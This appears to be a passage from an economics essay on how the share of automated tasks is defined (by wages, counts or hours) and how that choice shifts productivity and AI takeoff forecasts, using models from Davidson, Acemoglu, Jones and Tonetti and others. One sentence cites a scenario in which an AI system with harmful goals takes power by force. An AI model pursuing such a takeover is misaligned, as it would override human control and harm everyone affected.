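No value of ρ reproduces the example exactly. Very low values come fairly close, but they also imply that extra output from automated tasks is nearly useless unless people do more of all the other tasks. The clerks' new task of checking letters is too little evidence for such a strong claim about the whole economy. It would be simpler to increase the weights of the unautomated tasks directly, but they would then no longer be 2020 weights.

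It is also hard to decide which old task a new one is a use of. Checking AI's letters probably has most in common with writing letters, which AI has already automated. A modeller could instead call checking a use of judgement, which was always on the list. But if the entries are that abstract, the claim about 1700 no longer holds, because farmers used judgement too and machines hadn't automated it by 2020. The 80% is believable only if the entries are concrete tasks, such as deciding when to turn the hay, and computer programming is hard to describe as a new use of any of those.

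The approach matters most at the end of takeoff. Davidson describes the 100% mark as AI that could replace all human cognitive output. AI that can do every task on the 2020 list meets that description only if people have no other tasks to move to. In his model they have none, because every new task must be a use of an old one, and AI can already do all the old ones.

### Can AI finish the list?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine what happens to wages if AI keeps moving up a list of tasks ordered by complexity. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, AI eventually passes it, and wages collapse because machines can do everything people can. If there is no limit, some human tasks always remain, and wages may rise forever, provided that enough of the work is very complex.

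How much work remains on the unlimited list depends on how quickly tasks become rarer as they get harder. Suppose AI becomes able to handle tasks a million times as complex as before. If each tenfold step in complexity leaves 79% of the remaining work out of AI's reach, people still do about a quarter of it. If each step leaves 10%, they do a millionth. The automation share is below 100% in both cases, but in the second the shortfall is too small to matter much.

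The argument for a limit on task complexity is that the human brain has a finite capacity, so there should be some most complex task that a person can do. The number of tasks could still be unlimited, because people could keep inventing games, services and kinds of paperwork that are no harder than existing work. AI that could handle the hardest human task might then be able to do every new one.

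A common reply to the argument that new tasks will always keep people employed is that AI could learn those tasks too. When power looms took over weaving, the weavers could move to work that the looms couldn't learn. AI that learns as well as people do could start on a new task as soon as they did, or sooner, and each copy could pass on what it learned to all the others. In the five-task economy, AI would check its own letters, so the clerks wouldn't earn the $1,800.

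The reply depends on how quickly AI learns new work. If 60% of employment moved into new job titles between 1940 and 2018 at a steady rate, the rate was about 1.2% a year. A rough calculation can treat new titles as new tasks. If AI needed ten years to learn each one, about 11% of work would always be too new for it. With a one-year delay, the share would be 1.2%, and with a one-month delay, 0.1%. AI might also speed up the creation of new tasks. If they appeared ten times as fast, a one-year delay would again leave about 11%.

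AI could take a long time to automate new tasks because they come with few training examples, and large amounts of training data are one of AI's main advantages on older tasks. People also start with few examples, but they can often learn a new task from a colleague in an afternoon.

Learning an unfamiliar job is a cognitive task that people did in 2020. AI that could do everything on the 2020 list could therefore learn new work as well as people can, and it would then matter little whether the share was measured against the old list or the current one. The choice could matter a lot just before AI reached that point, because employers pay for little time spent learning new jobs. AI could do 95% or even 99% of the 2020 list, weighted by wages, while still being poor at learning new jobs, and people would keep moving into tasks that AI couldn't yet do.

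## How the share enters equations for output and growth

The simplest equation that uses an automation share is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving on that work

Suppose AI cuts the cost of data entry and correspondence in the five-task economy by 40%. These tasks account for 30% of wages, so the gain in output is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. Using their 60% share of hours instead would overstate the gain as 24%. Multiplying the wage share by the cost reduction follows from Hulten's theorem, so it holds only for small changes.

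### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu used this formula to forecast AI's effect over ten years on total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. He put the share of tasks exposed to AI at 20% and the share of those that are profitable to automate at 23%, so AI affects 4.6% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23). AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

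Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two calculations side by side. The last column below is an additional calculation that uses logarithms to divide up the gap between the two results, because the ratios multiply.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
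|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The first two inputs together give the share of tasks affected, which is 4.6% in one forecast and 30% in the other. This difference accounts for 80% of the gap. The economists disagree much less about how much AI saves where firms use it.

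Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study that scored the abilities jobs require. They acknowledge that this is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but expect the two to be similar unless exposed tasks cluster in a few sectors. In the five-task economy, using the share of tasks in place of the share of GDP would double the forecast. In the real economy, it could make the forecast too high or too low, since Bouquet and Sheffi found that the tasks AI could speed up pay more than average.

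Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% is for computer vision at the costs of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that those costs won't fall. If computing gets 22% cheaper each year, the same underlying study implies about 50% after ten years. Combining Acemoglu's 20% exposure with Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs gives a gain of 2.3% over the decade.

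The savings come from trials of early AI tools. Acemoglu took the average of two productivity gains, 40% for analysts and 14% for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% gain that customer service staff reached after a few months, and added a trial in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left out that trial because its task was too narrow. Both forecasts treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in costs, which can overstate the saving. If workers produce 40% more per hour, each unit takes 1/1.4 = 71% of the old time, so the saving is only 29%.

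Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a similar formula for three scenarios in 2030. In the middle one, AI affects 30% of tasks, weighted by what employers paid for them in 2024. People use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks, such as individual contract reviews, and it lowers the cost of each instance by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. Labour receives 60% of income, so TFP rises by about

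0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, and the same multiplication gives a 14.4% rise in TFP. GDP rises more than TFP, partly because firms also invest in more capital. It rises by 8.3% in the middle scenario and 32% in the extreme one.

In their formula, a given fall in costs adds the same amount to productivity whether AI replaces a worker or helps one. An exposure score is therefore less misleading here than in a forecast of job losses, as long as the analyst multiplies it by a realistic cost saving. Whether AI replaces or helps workers does affect how income is divided. In the extreme scenario, where AI does 90% of its work without a person, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

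### A production function with fixed spending shares

A takeoff model also has to predict what happens as the amount of AI keeps growing. For that it needs a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. A simple one is

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

Y is output. K is capital, such as buildings and machines, apart from the computers that run AI. L is the amount of human labour, C is the amount of work AI can do, and f is the automation share. The function follows from a few assumptions:

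1. Half of all income goes to capital and half to work that people or AI do. If N is the total amount of that work, Y = K^0.5 × N^0.5.
2. The tasks combine by multiplication, so N = x_1^w_1 × x_2^w_2 × ..., where x_i is the amount of task i and w_i is its weight. The weights add up to 1.
3. AI does tasks with a total weight of f, and people do the rest, with a total weight of 1 − f. With this kind of function, it is most efficient for people to divide their time in proportion to the weights. Each human task then gets w_i/(1−f) of L, and each automated task gets w_i/f of C.
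4. Substituting these amounts into step 2 gives N = constant × L^(1−f) × C^f. Substituting that into step 1, and choosing units that make the constant 1, gives the function.

While f stays the same, the growth rate of output is the sum of three terms:

growth of Y = 0.5 × growth of K + 0.5(1−f) × growth of L + 0.5f × growth of C

The last term is AI's contribution. If f is 30% and the amount of AI work grows by 20% a year, AI adds 0.5 × 0.30 × 20% = 3 percentage points to annual growth.

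In this function, w_i is the constant fraction of spending on work that goes to task i. It equals the task's share of wages only in a base year before automation, when all spending on work is wages. If f were measured from later wages, it would be zero in the five-task economy, and the equation would wrongly imply that more AI adds nothing to output.

When f itself rises, the constant in step 4 changes too. For a small rise, output grows by a further

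0.5 × rise in f × ln(AI work per unit of weight / human work per unit of weight)

If f rises by one percentage point and AI supplies ten times as much work per unit of weight as people do, output rises by 0.5 × 0.01 × 2.3, or about 1.2%. If AI supplies only as much as people do, output doesn't change at first, but it rises later as AI's output in the newly automated tasks grows faster than people's would have.

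The function's main weakness is that enough AI can make up for a shortage of anything else. Even if f is only 1%, output has no upper limit as C grows. Enough data entry could then compensate for having hardly any software or legal work.

### Why plentiful tasks lose weight

Most of these economists instead assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. A common production function for this, with capital treated as one more input or left out for simplicity, is

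Y = (sum of w_i × x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x_i is the amount of task i relative to the base year, so every x_i starts at 1, and w_i is the task's share of spending in that year. The parameter ρ is negative, so the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ), is below one. As ρ approaches zero, the equation approaches the multiplication in step 2.

A task's current share of spending is

s_i = w_i × x_i^ρ / sum(w_j × x_j^ρ)

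Suppose ρ is −1 and AI doubles the amount of data entry and correspondence, while the amount of other work stays the same. The price of the automated work falls by about 65%, so its share of spending drops from 30% to 18% even though employers buy twice as much of it. Output rises by 18%. If AI later increases the automated work from ten times the original amount to twenty times, output rises by only 2%, because employers already have far more of it than they can use without more of the other tasks.

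The next table shows how strongly output depends on ρ when the automated tasks start with a weight of 30%. Output is 1 in the base year.

| ρ | σ | Who uses it | Output with ten times the automated work | Automated tasks' share of spending | Output with unlimited automated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The previous function | 2.00 | 30% | No limit |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | Davidson's best guess | 1.58 | 12% | 2.04 |
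| −1 | 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues | 1.37 | 4% | 1.43 |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.16 | 0.2% | 1.17 |

The automation share by base-year wages is 30% in every row. However, AI's contribution to growth at any moment is its *current* share of spending multiplied by the growth of its output. A modeller therefore needs base-year weights to set up the equation and current shares to calculate what more AI would add. Korinek and colleagues use weights from 2024 and let the shares move as costs change. Partly because the shares move, their exact gain in the middle scenario is 2.9%, slightly below the 3.2% from multiplication.

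The table assumes that no workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they do move and are just as productive there, the limit in the bottom row rises from 1.17 to 1.66.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the same simplification when they ask what would happen if AI did cognitive work worth a third of GDP in unlimited amounts. With σ at 0.3, their formula gives

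(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) = 1.19

or a gain of 19% (they report 18%). They consider this small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. But the calculation leaves out whatever the displaced workers do next. If another third of GDP goes to human physical work and the last third to capital, and all the cognitive workers move to physical work, the gain rises to about 48%. For software, with about 2% of GDP, the same formula gives a gain of less than 1%.

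The choice of σ also helps explain the fourfold limit on GDP in the *Takeoff speeds report*. With ρ at −0.5, an unlimited supply of the work that started with half the weight multiplies output by 0.5^(−2) = 4. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the factor is 1.35, so two modellers could agree on every automation percentage and still disagree this much about output.

Jones and Tonetti base their value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, on studies of how easily capital and labour replace each other. A review of those studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by moving tasks from people to machines. Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates of the elasticity between tasks are above one, so the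 value of σ isn't settled.

Spending on computers is consistent with a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. Computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. But the share had risen during the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper. The share probably falls as computing gets cheaper and rises as computers take on more tasks.

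### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, they needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which is not in official statistics. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, limited to tasks that people could do in principle and that the sector already did in 1950. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, giving partial credit for partly automated tasks.

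The average share of tasks automated across private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

These figures are consistent with Davidson's estimate that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks in 2023. Jones and Tonetti include physical tasks and count all the work machines have taken over, including what they already did in 1950. Davidson starts from the work people were still paid for in 2020. Setting f to 81% in the first production function would count many machines twice, since they are already part of K.

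To separate the sources of productivity growth, Jones and Tonetti use the equation

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is what growth would be if machines and people improved at their tasks at the same rate. The estimate starts from labour productivity, which grew by 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from concentrating people on fewer tasks, and with σ at 0.3 this part is 1.7% / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4%. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Actual TFP growth was 1.2% and capital's average share was 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

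They then imagine that machines had kept improving at that rate after 1950 but had never taken over another task. As the output of the old automated tasks became plentiful, their share of income would have fallen from about 35% to almost nothing by 2023. In reality, new automation raised capital's share to 42%. Without that new automation, private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth since 1950.

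By another definition, automation contributed nothing. Firms in the model automate a task as soon as a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself saves no money. All the gains come afterwards, as the machine improves. The two definitions give different answers for the same model because only one credits automation with those later gains.

The 87% also depends heavily on assumptions. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean productivity would have fallen without new automation. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their calculated advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no percentage for private business in that case. They plan to repeat the labelling to estimate its margin of error.

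They weight the tasks equally because the productivity terms in their model already reflect each task's importance. This is consistent with their equations, but it makes the results sensitive to how ChatGPT divides up the work. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, of which machines did 33 in 1950 and 81 in 2023. If ChatGPT had split ten of the tasks that people still do into two each, the automated shares would be 30% and 74%. The yearly rate of automation would fall from 1.7% to 1.3%, and machines' calculated advantage would fall from 3.6 points to about 2.3.

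### Simulating AI with weak links

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to project growth, including the effect of automation on research. In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Annual growth rises only from about 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some of the tasks.

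Whether growth eventually runs away depends largely on how fast machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + rate of automation / (1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

If Φ (phi) is above 1, growth keeps accelerating without limit. People improve by 0.5% a year in both versions, and the rule uses an initial growth rate of 3%. Φ is about 1 in the private business version, where the rate of automation is 1.7%, and about 2 in the computer version, where it is 4%. Halving the private business automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.6, which is another reason to measure past automation better.

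Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives weak links as the main reason why economists expect less growth than people in the AI industry do. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects more to Jones and Tonetti's timing. It expects automation to come sooner than they allow, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of what appears to be a later version of their paper.

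Even if weak links are as important as Jones and Tonetti think, growth depends heavily on how fast tasks are automated. Suppose machines are so plentiful that only human work limits output, and σ is 0.3. If machines then automate half of the remaining human tasks, and the displaced workers are equally productive at the other half, output per worker rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. At the computer industry's historical rate of automation, this would take about 17 years, so growth would be about 6% a year. If it took three years, about as long as Davidson's median takeoff from 20% to 100%, growth would be nearly 40% a year.

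## Tasks kept for humans by preference, law or status

Suppose AI learns to do every task in the five-task economy, but clients will negotiate only with a person. Negotiation accounts for $800 of the $4,000 wage bill. The automation share is 100% if it includes every task AI could do, but 80% if it includes only the tasks employers could hand over to AI.

Work can stay with people even when AI is capable of doing it, because buyers want a human provider, the law requires one, or the work's value lies in human rank or competition.

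### When buyers want a person

Hiding who made a product can show what buyers care about. If they prefer the human version without knowing which one it is, AI is worse at the task, but if they prefer it only once they know, they value having a human do the work.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran this test in *Creative destruction* with 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 simple computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed some of the games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. A language model designed the others by writing a single instruction to the same agent, and it couldn't try out the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay, up to $1, to play a game instead of a basic version of it.

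Buyers who didn't know who had designed the games would pay 6.8 cents more for those designed by AI than for those designed by people. Buyers who did know would pay 6.0 cents more, which is statistically indistinguishable from 6.8. Telling them the money would go to the human designer made no difference either. So people had no advantage in designing these games, and buyers didn't pay extra for a human designer.

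The purchases were tiny, though, and the buyers didn't know the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann say that buyers who knew a designer might behave differently, and that the results may not extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music.

People may also say they prefer human work but be unwilling to pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they were willing to pay as much, and do as much work, to finish reading it.

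The case for a lasting preference is stronger where customers meet the provider. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the "relational sector" and includes teachers, nurses, therapists and clergy, whose attention, memory or presence is part of the service. One of the essay's examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and now hires more baristas per store. But the company's chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats, so the example isn't clear evidence that customers were paying for people.

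Live music is a better example, since fans can hear recordings for almost nothing. According to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026), a record 159 million people attended Live Nation's shows in 2025, and the company's revenue passed $25 billion. That revenue is still only about 0.02% of world GDP.

In care work, AI already does well at one part of the task, writing empathic messages. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which raters judged AI's messages to be better than people's, even when doctors had written the human ones. Paying people to write better messages didn't close the gap. The exchanges were short and anonymous, so the studies don't show that AI could replace a therapist whom a client has known for years. But they suggest that clients who insist on a human therapist want something besides well-written messages.

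*Human or Robot?* (2025) describes research in which customers preferred a robot to a person when buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, because they felt less judged.

Public support for automating jobs depends heavily on how good AI is. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of 2,357 American adults, covering 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI did the job better and more cheaply. A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits even then. But respondents were only saying what they thought was acceptable, and didn't have to pay the higher price of a human.

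### When the law requires a person

An AI system might recommend the same prison sentence a judge would choose, but only a judge can impose it. The AI lacks legal authority, which better training can't provide.

In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) try to measure how much work such rules affect. They used three language models to rate 23,850 pieces of work in 923 occupations, based on what it would take for AI to halve the time a worker spends on each piece. The models scored each piece from 0 to 4 on three scales: how hard the thinking is, how much physical sensing or handling it needs, and how far laws, professional standards or social norms restrict it. The researchers then weighted the pieces by working time.

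| Requirement, added to those above | Share of US working time that passes |
|---|---|
| AI can handle the thinking | 93.7% |
| The work is purely digital | 44.7% |
| No law or professional standard gets in the way | 40.2% |

The physical requirement removes 49 percentage points, while law and professional standards remove only 4.5 more. Legal and professional restrictions apply to 19.6% of all working time, but an earlier test already excludes most of that work, such as surgery. Professional standards account for 11.5 of the 19.6 points, and statutes for 8.0.

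The remaining 0.1 points cover acts that need a person by definition, including sworn testimony, jury deliberation, sacraments and giving informed consent. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga mention a precedent from the early 18th century, when Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi ruled that a golem, an artificial human, couldn't count towards the ten people needed for Jewish communal prayer, whatever it was able to do.

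The 19.6% probably understates how much work the law reserves for people, because a restriction counts only if it stops a licensed professional from *using* AI. Reading a scan doesn't count as restricted, because a doctor may use AI to help, even though the law still requires a doctor to make the diagnosis. More work would count as restricted if the test were whether AI could legally replace the professional.

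However, a licence may be needed for only a small part of a job. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga call this a "thin chokepoint". A nurse needs a licence to give controlled drugs, but not to record a patient's details. In their illustration, such tasks make up 20% of a nurse's work. If AI halved the time spent on the other 80%, each nurse could care for about 1.7 times as many patients, and if AI did all of it, five times as many. The law would still ensure that hospitals employ nurses, but it wouldn't guarantee the number of jobs.

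The share of tasks covered by these chokepoints is uncertain. Estimates from different language models range from 11% to 44% for the same 18 occupations.

The share of work reserved for humans also depends on what the law requires the person to do. Suppose a lawyer has to sign each of the ten contracts in the five-task economy. If each signature takes three minutes, the reserved work costs $40, or 1% of the wage bill. If the lawyer must also spend half an hour reading each contract before signing, the reading adds $400, or 10%.

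### When the value lies in rank or competition

Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people still follow the human championship. A chess program can't win that title however well it plays, because the contest is meant to find the best human player.

People can also gain rank by owning something that others can't have. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that buyers will pay more for a product as the seller bars more people from getting it. In one experiment, the amount they would pay roughly doubled when they learned that a random group would be excluded, although the product was the same and the buyers were anonymous. This demand may have no natural limit, because even if everyone gets more of a good such as food, they can't all have more than their neighbours.

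Demand for rank isn't necessarily demand for human work. A seller can make an AI-generated picture exclusive by printing only one copy. Imas reports an experiment with art prints in which exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-made work, so human involvement seems to increase the premium for exclusivity. People can also compete for things that take hardly any labour to provide, such as houses with a sea view.

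A customer's sense of status sometimes depends on being served by a human. *Human or Robot?* also cites a finding that customers in luxury settings are less keen on robots because they want to feel superior to whoever serves them.

### What workers want to hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted AI to do particular tasks for them completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Before answering, workers considered their job security and whether they enjoyed the task.

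The average answer was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks. It was 4 or more for 7.1% and 2 or less for 6.2%, so strong enthusiasm and strong resistance were both rare. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

In interviews, 28% of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their jobs. Among them, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable enough, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% (less than 5% of everyone surveyed) mentioned AI's lack of human qualities. The survey ended in May 2025, and doubts about accuracy should become less common as AI improves.

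The 6.2% reflects workers' preferences, so it isn't an estimate of how much work will stay human. A designer who loves drawing logos can't keep the task if clients are happy with cheaper AI logos. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) use the same survey to judge AI benchmarks and acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out those of consumers and firms. The survey also excludes physical work, which makes up much of nursing and childcare.

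### How far reserved work limits output

If some tasks always need a person, they may limit how much the economy can produce. The size of that limit follows from the production function in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Let w be the share of base-year spending that goes to reserved tasks, H the amount of human work on them, and A the amount of everything else, with H and A both equal to 1 in the base year. Then

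Y = ((1 − w) × A^ρ + w × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

1. Because ρ is negative, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as automated output grows. With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, for example, A^ρ is 1/√A.
2. With unlimited automated output, only the reserved tasks are left in the brackets, so Y = (w × H^ρ)^(1/ρ) = w^(1/ρ) × H.
3. With ρ at −0.5, the cap is therefore w^(−2) × H.

With w at 0.5 and H fixed at 1, this gives the fourfold limit in Davidson's model, where physical capital is the fixed half.

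When some tasks are reserved for humans, H can rise because workers displaced by AI can move into those tasks. If 5% of work stays human and everyone moves there, H becomes 20, and the cap is 0.05^(−2) × 20 = 8,000. With ρ at −1, the cap is 0.05^(−1) × 20 = 400. The table also includes Jones and Tonetti's value for ρ, −2.33.

| Work that stays human | Cap on output, ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2.33 |
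|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 125 times | 25 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 8,000 times | 400 times | 72 times |
| 1% | 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

A small amount of work reserved for humans is therefore a weak reason to expect a small economic effect. An economy growing 30% a year would still take 34 years to become 8,000 times as large.

These caps assume that displaced workers are as good at the reserved tasks as the people already doing them, though most clerks couldn't easily become therapists. They also assume that nothing else runs short. If physical capital has half the weight and stays fixed, and reserved tasks have 5% of the other half, the cap is 3.9, compared with 4 without any reserved tasks, so capital is the main constraint in that case.

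A single value of ρ may not suit all reserved work. If every contract needs a signature, extra contracts are useless without extra signatures. If 5% of work were reserved and had to be used in fixed proportion to the rest, output could reach at most 20 times its original level. But an economy can produce more cars without more sermons, and a human service does not cap output if people readily accept other things in its place.

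### Will reserved work grow or disappear?

Imas expects spending and jobs to shift towards work where it matters that a human does it. A similar shift moved workers out of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although farms now produce far more. As food became cheaper and people became richer, they spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in prices explain the rest.

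What rich households buy now may indicate what others would buy as their incomes rise. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But this doesn't show that rich people would refuse a machine that offered something as good as a private tutor or a fine restaurant, because few machines do yet.

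In the production function, automated goods become very cheap, which is a separate reason to expect reserved work to take a growing share of spending. The next table shows the case where 5% of work is reserved, everyone has moved into it, and ρ is −0.5.

| Automated output, compared with the base year | Total output | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 89 times | 11% |
| 10,000 times | 2,300 times | 54% |
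| 1,000,000 times | 6,800 times | 92% |

In all three rows, everyone with a job does reserved work, but that work gets most of the spending only after the economy has grown enormously. Total pay has still risen about ninefold in the top row, because 11% of the much larger economy is more than all of the original one. Imas similarly accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that it won't reach zero.

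Lasting demand for human providers is one of the few things that could prevent the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh predict under full automation. Korinek and Juelfs call jobs that survive on such demand "nostalgic" in *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work* (2023).

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect demand for human workers to fade within one to three years where AI is much cheaper, as in tutoring. They expect professional standards to keep tasks for humans for three to five years, and statutes for five to fifteen. Acts that need a person by definition would stay human for more than twenty. These estimates are judgements based on American institutions, and the shortest looks too short for services like childcare. The law may even start to favour AI. Company directors have a duty to make informed decisions, and a court might one day decide that they breach it by ignoring a better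 AI adviser.

Some opposition to AI may be harder to overcome. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which most American opponents of AI said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. But the readers who rated the AI-labelled story lower were willing to pay just as much for it, so people who oppose AI in a survey may still buy its products if they are cheaper. The best evidence suggests that preferences for human work will weaken for products made by strangers. There is hardly any evidence about what people would pay for long relationships, such as those with a therapist or a priest.

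People may also keep some work that nobody has reserved for them. *What will remain for people to do* argues that even if machines were better at everything, it would be efficient to leave people the tasks at which they have a comparative advantage. AI could do those tasks too, so a measure of capability should count them as automatable.

### Limits on deployment and limits on capability

A law that reserves sentencing for judges limits where courts can use AI, but not how well AI can reason about a case. AI could therefore reach 100% on a measure of capability while people still did a lot of paid work.

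Davidson's definition treats law and preference differently. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives regulation as a reason why firms might not automate a task that AI can readily perform, so a legal ban doesn't lower the share. But the definition also requires the switch to be profitable, and replacing a therapist with AI wouldn't be profitable if clients refused to use it. Read literally, the definition doesn't count work as automatable if buyers insist on a person, so the share might never reach 100%. Davidson probably didn't intend this, since he treats 100% as a milestone that AI will reach. Reporting two shares would avoid the problem. One would cover the tasks AI can do as well as a person when nobody knows who did the work, and the other would cover the tasks that buyers and the law will accept from AI.

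The difference between the work AI can do and the work it is given matters most when AI is dangerous. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until an AI system with harmful goals takes power by force. Until then, the share of work handed over to AI would stay near zero, even if AI could do all of it.

Keeping some tasks for humans is also unlikely to slow AI research much, because programmers don't need a licence and few users care whether a person wrote the code.

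## How the definition changes a takeoff forecast

A takeoff model turns an automation share into a forecast in years. In Davidson's feedback loop, more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, including research that makes effective compute grow faster. The length of takeoff follows a simple rule:

years = effective compute gap / yearly growth in effective compute

with both counted in factors of ten. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes four factors of ten. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow by about half a factor of ten a year, so takeoff would last 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

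His full model adds some bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years. It then lets AI speed up research, which shortens it to about 5 years. The median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is about 3 years.

### One system, three forecasts

This example is illustrative and is not output from Davidson's model. Suppose the automation share starts at 20% and rises steadily by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, reaching 100% after four such increases. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, the share rises by 10 points a year.

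The AI in the five-task economy does data entry and customer correspondence, which is 30% of the work by wages, 40% by count and 60% by hours. An analyst who places all three readings on the same line would calculate

years left = (100% − share) / 10 points a year

and get 7, 6 or 4 years for the same AI.

The forecasts differ even more if AI speeds up research. Suppose AI automates a share f of research tasks and the researchers move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people, so research goes at least that much faster. If effective compute speeds up by the same factor, the automation share rises by 10/(1 − f) points a year. Adding up the time for each small step to 100% gives

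years left = (1 − f)² / 0.2

Starting from 20%, this comes to 3.2 years instead of 8. Davidson's simulations shorten the time by about the same factor, 2.5.

| Weights | Share | Years left, constant speed | Years left, faster research | AI's contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 30% | 7 | 2.5 | 15 points |
| Count | 40% | 6 | 1.8 | 20 points |
| Hours | 60% | 4 | 0.8 | 30 points |

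If progress continues at a constant speed, weighting tasks by wages gives a forecast less than twice as long as weighting them by hours. If automation speeds up research, the wage-weighted forecast is about three times as long, because a higher automated share both leaves less to automate and makes progress faster.

The last column uses the growth formula with fixed spending shares and assumes that the amount of AI work grows at 100% a year. Only the wage share is valid in this formula, and with it AI adds 0.5 × 0.30 × 100% = 15 percentage points. The formula treats growth as continuous, so 100% means more than doubling within the year. If AI work exactly doubled, output would rise by 11% with the wage share and 23% with the hours share.

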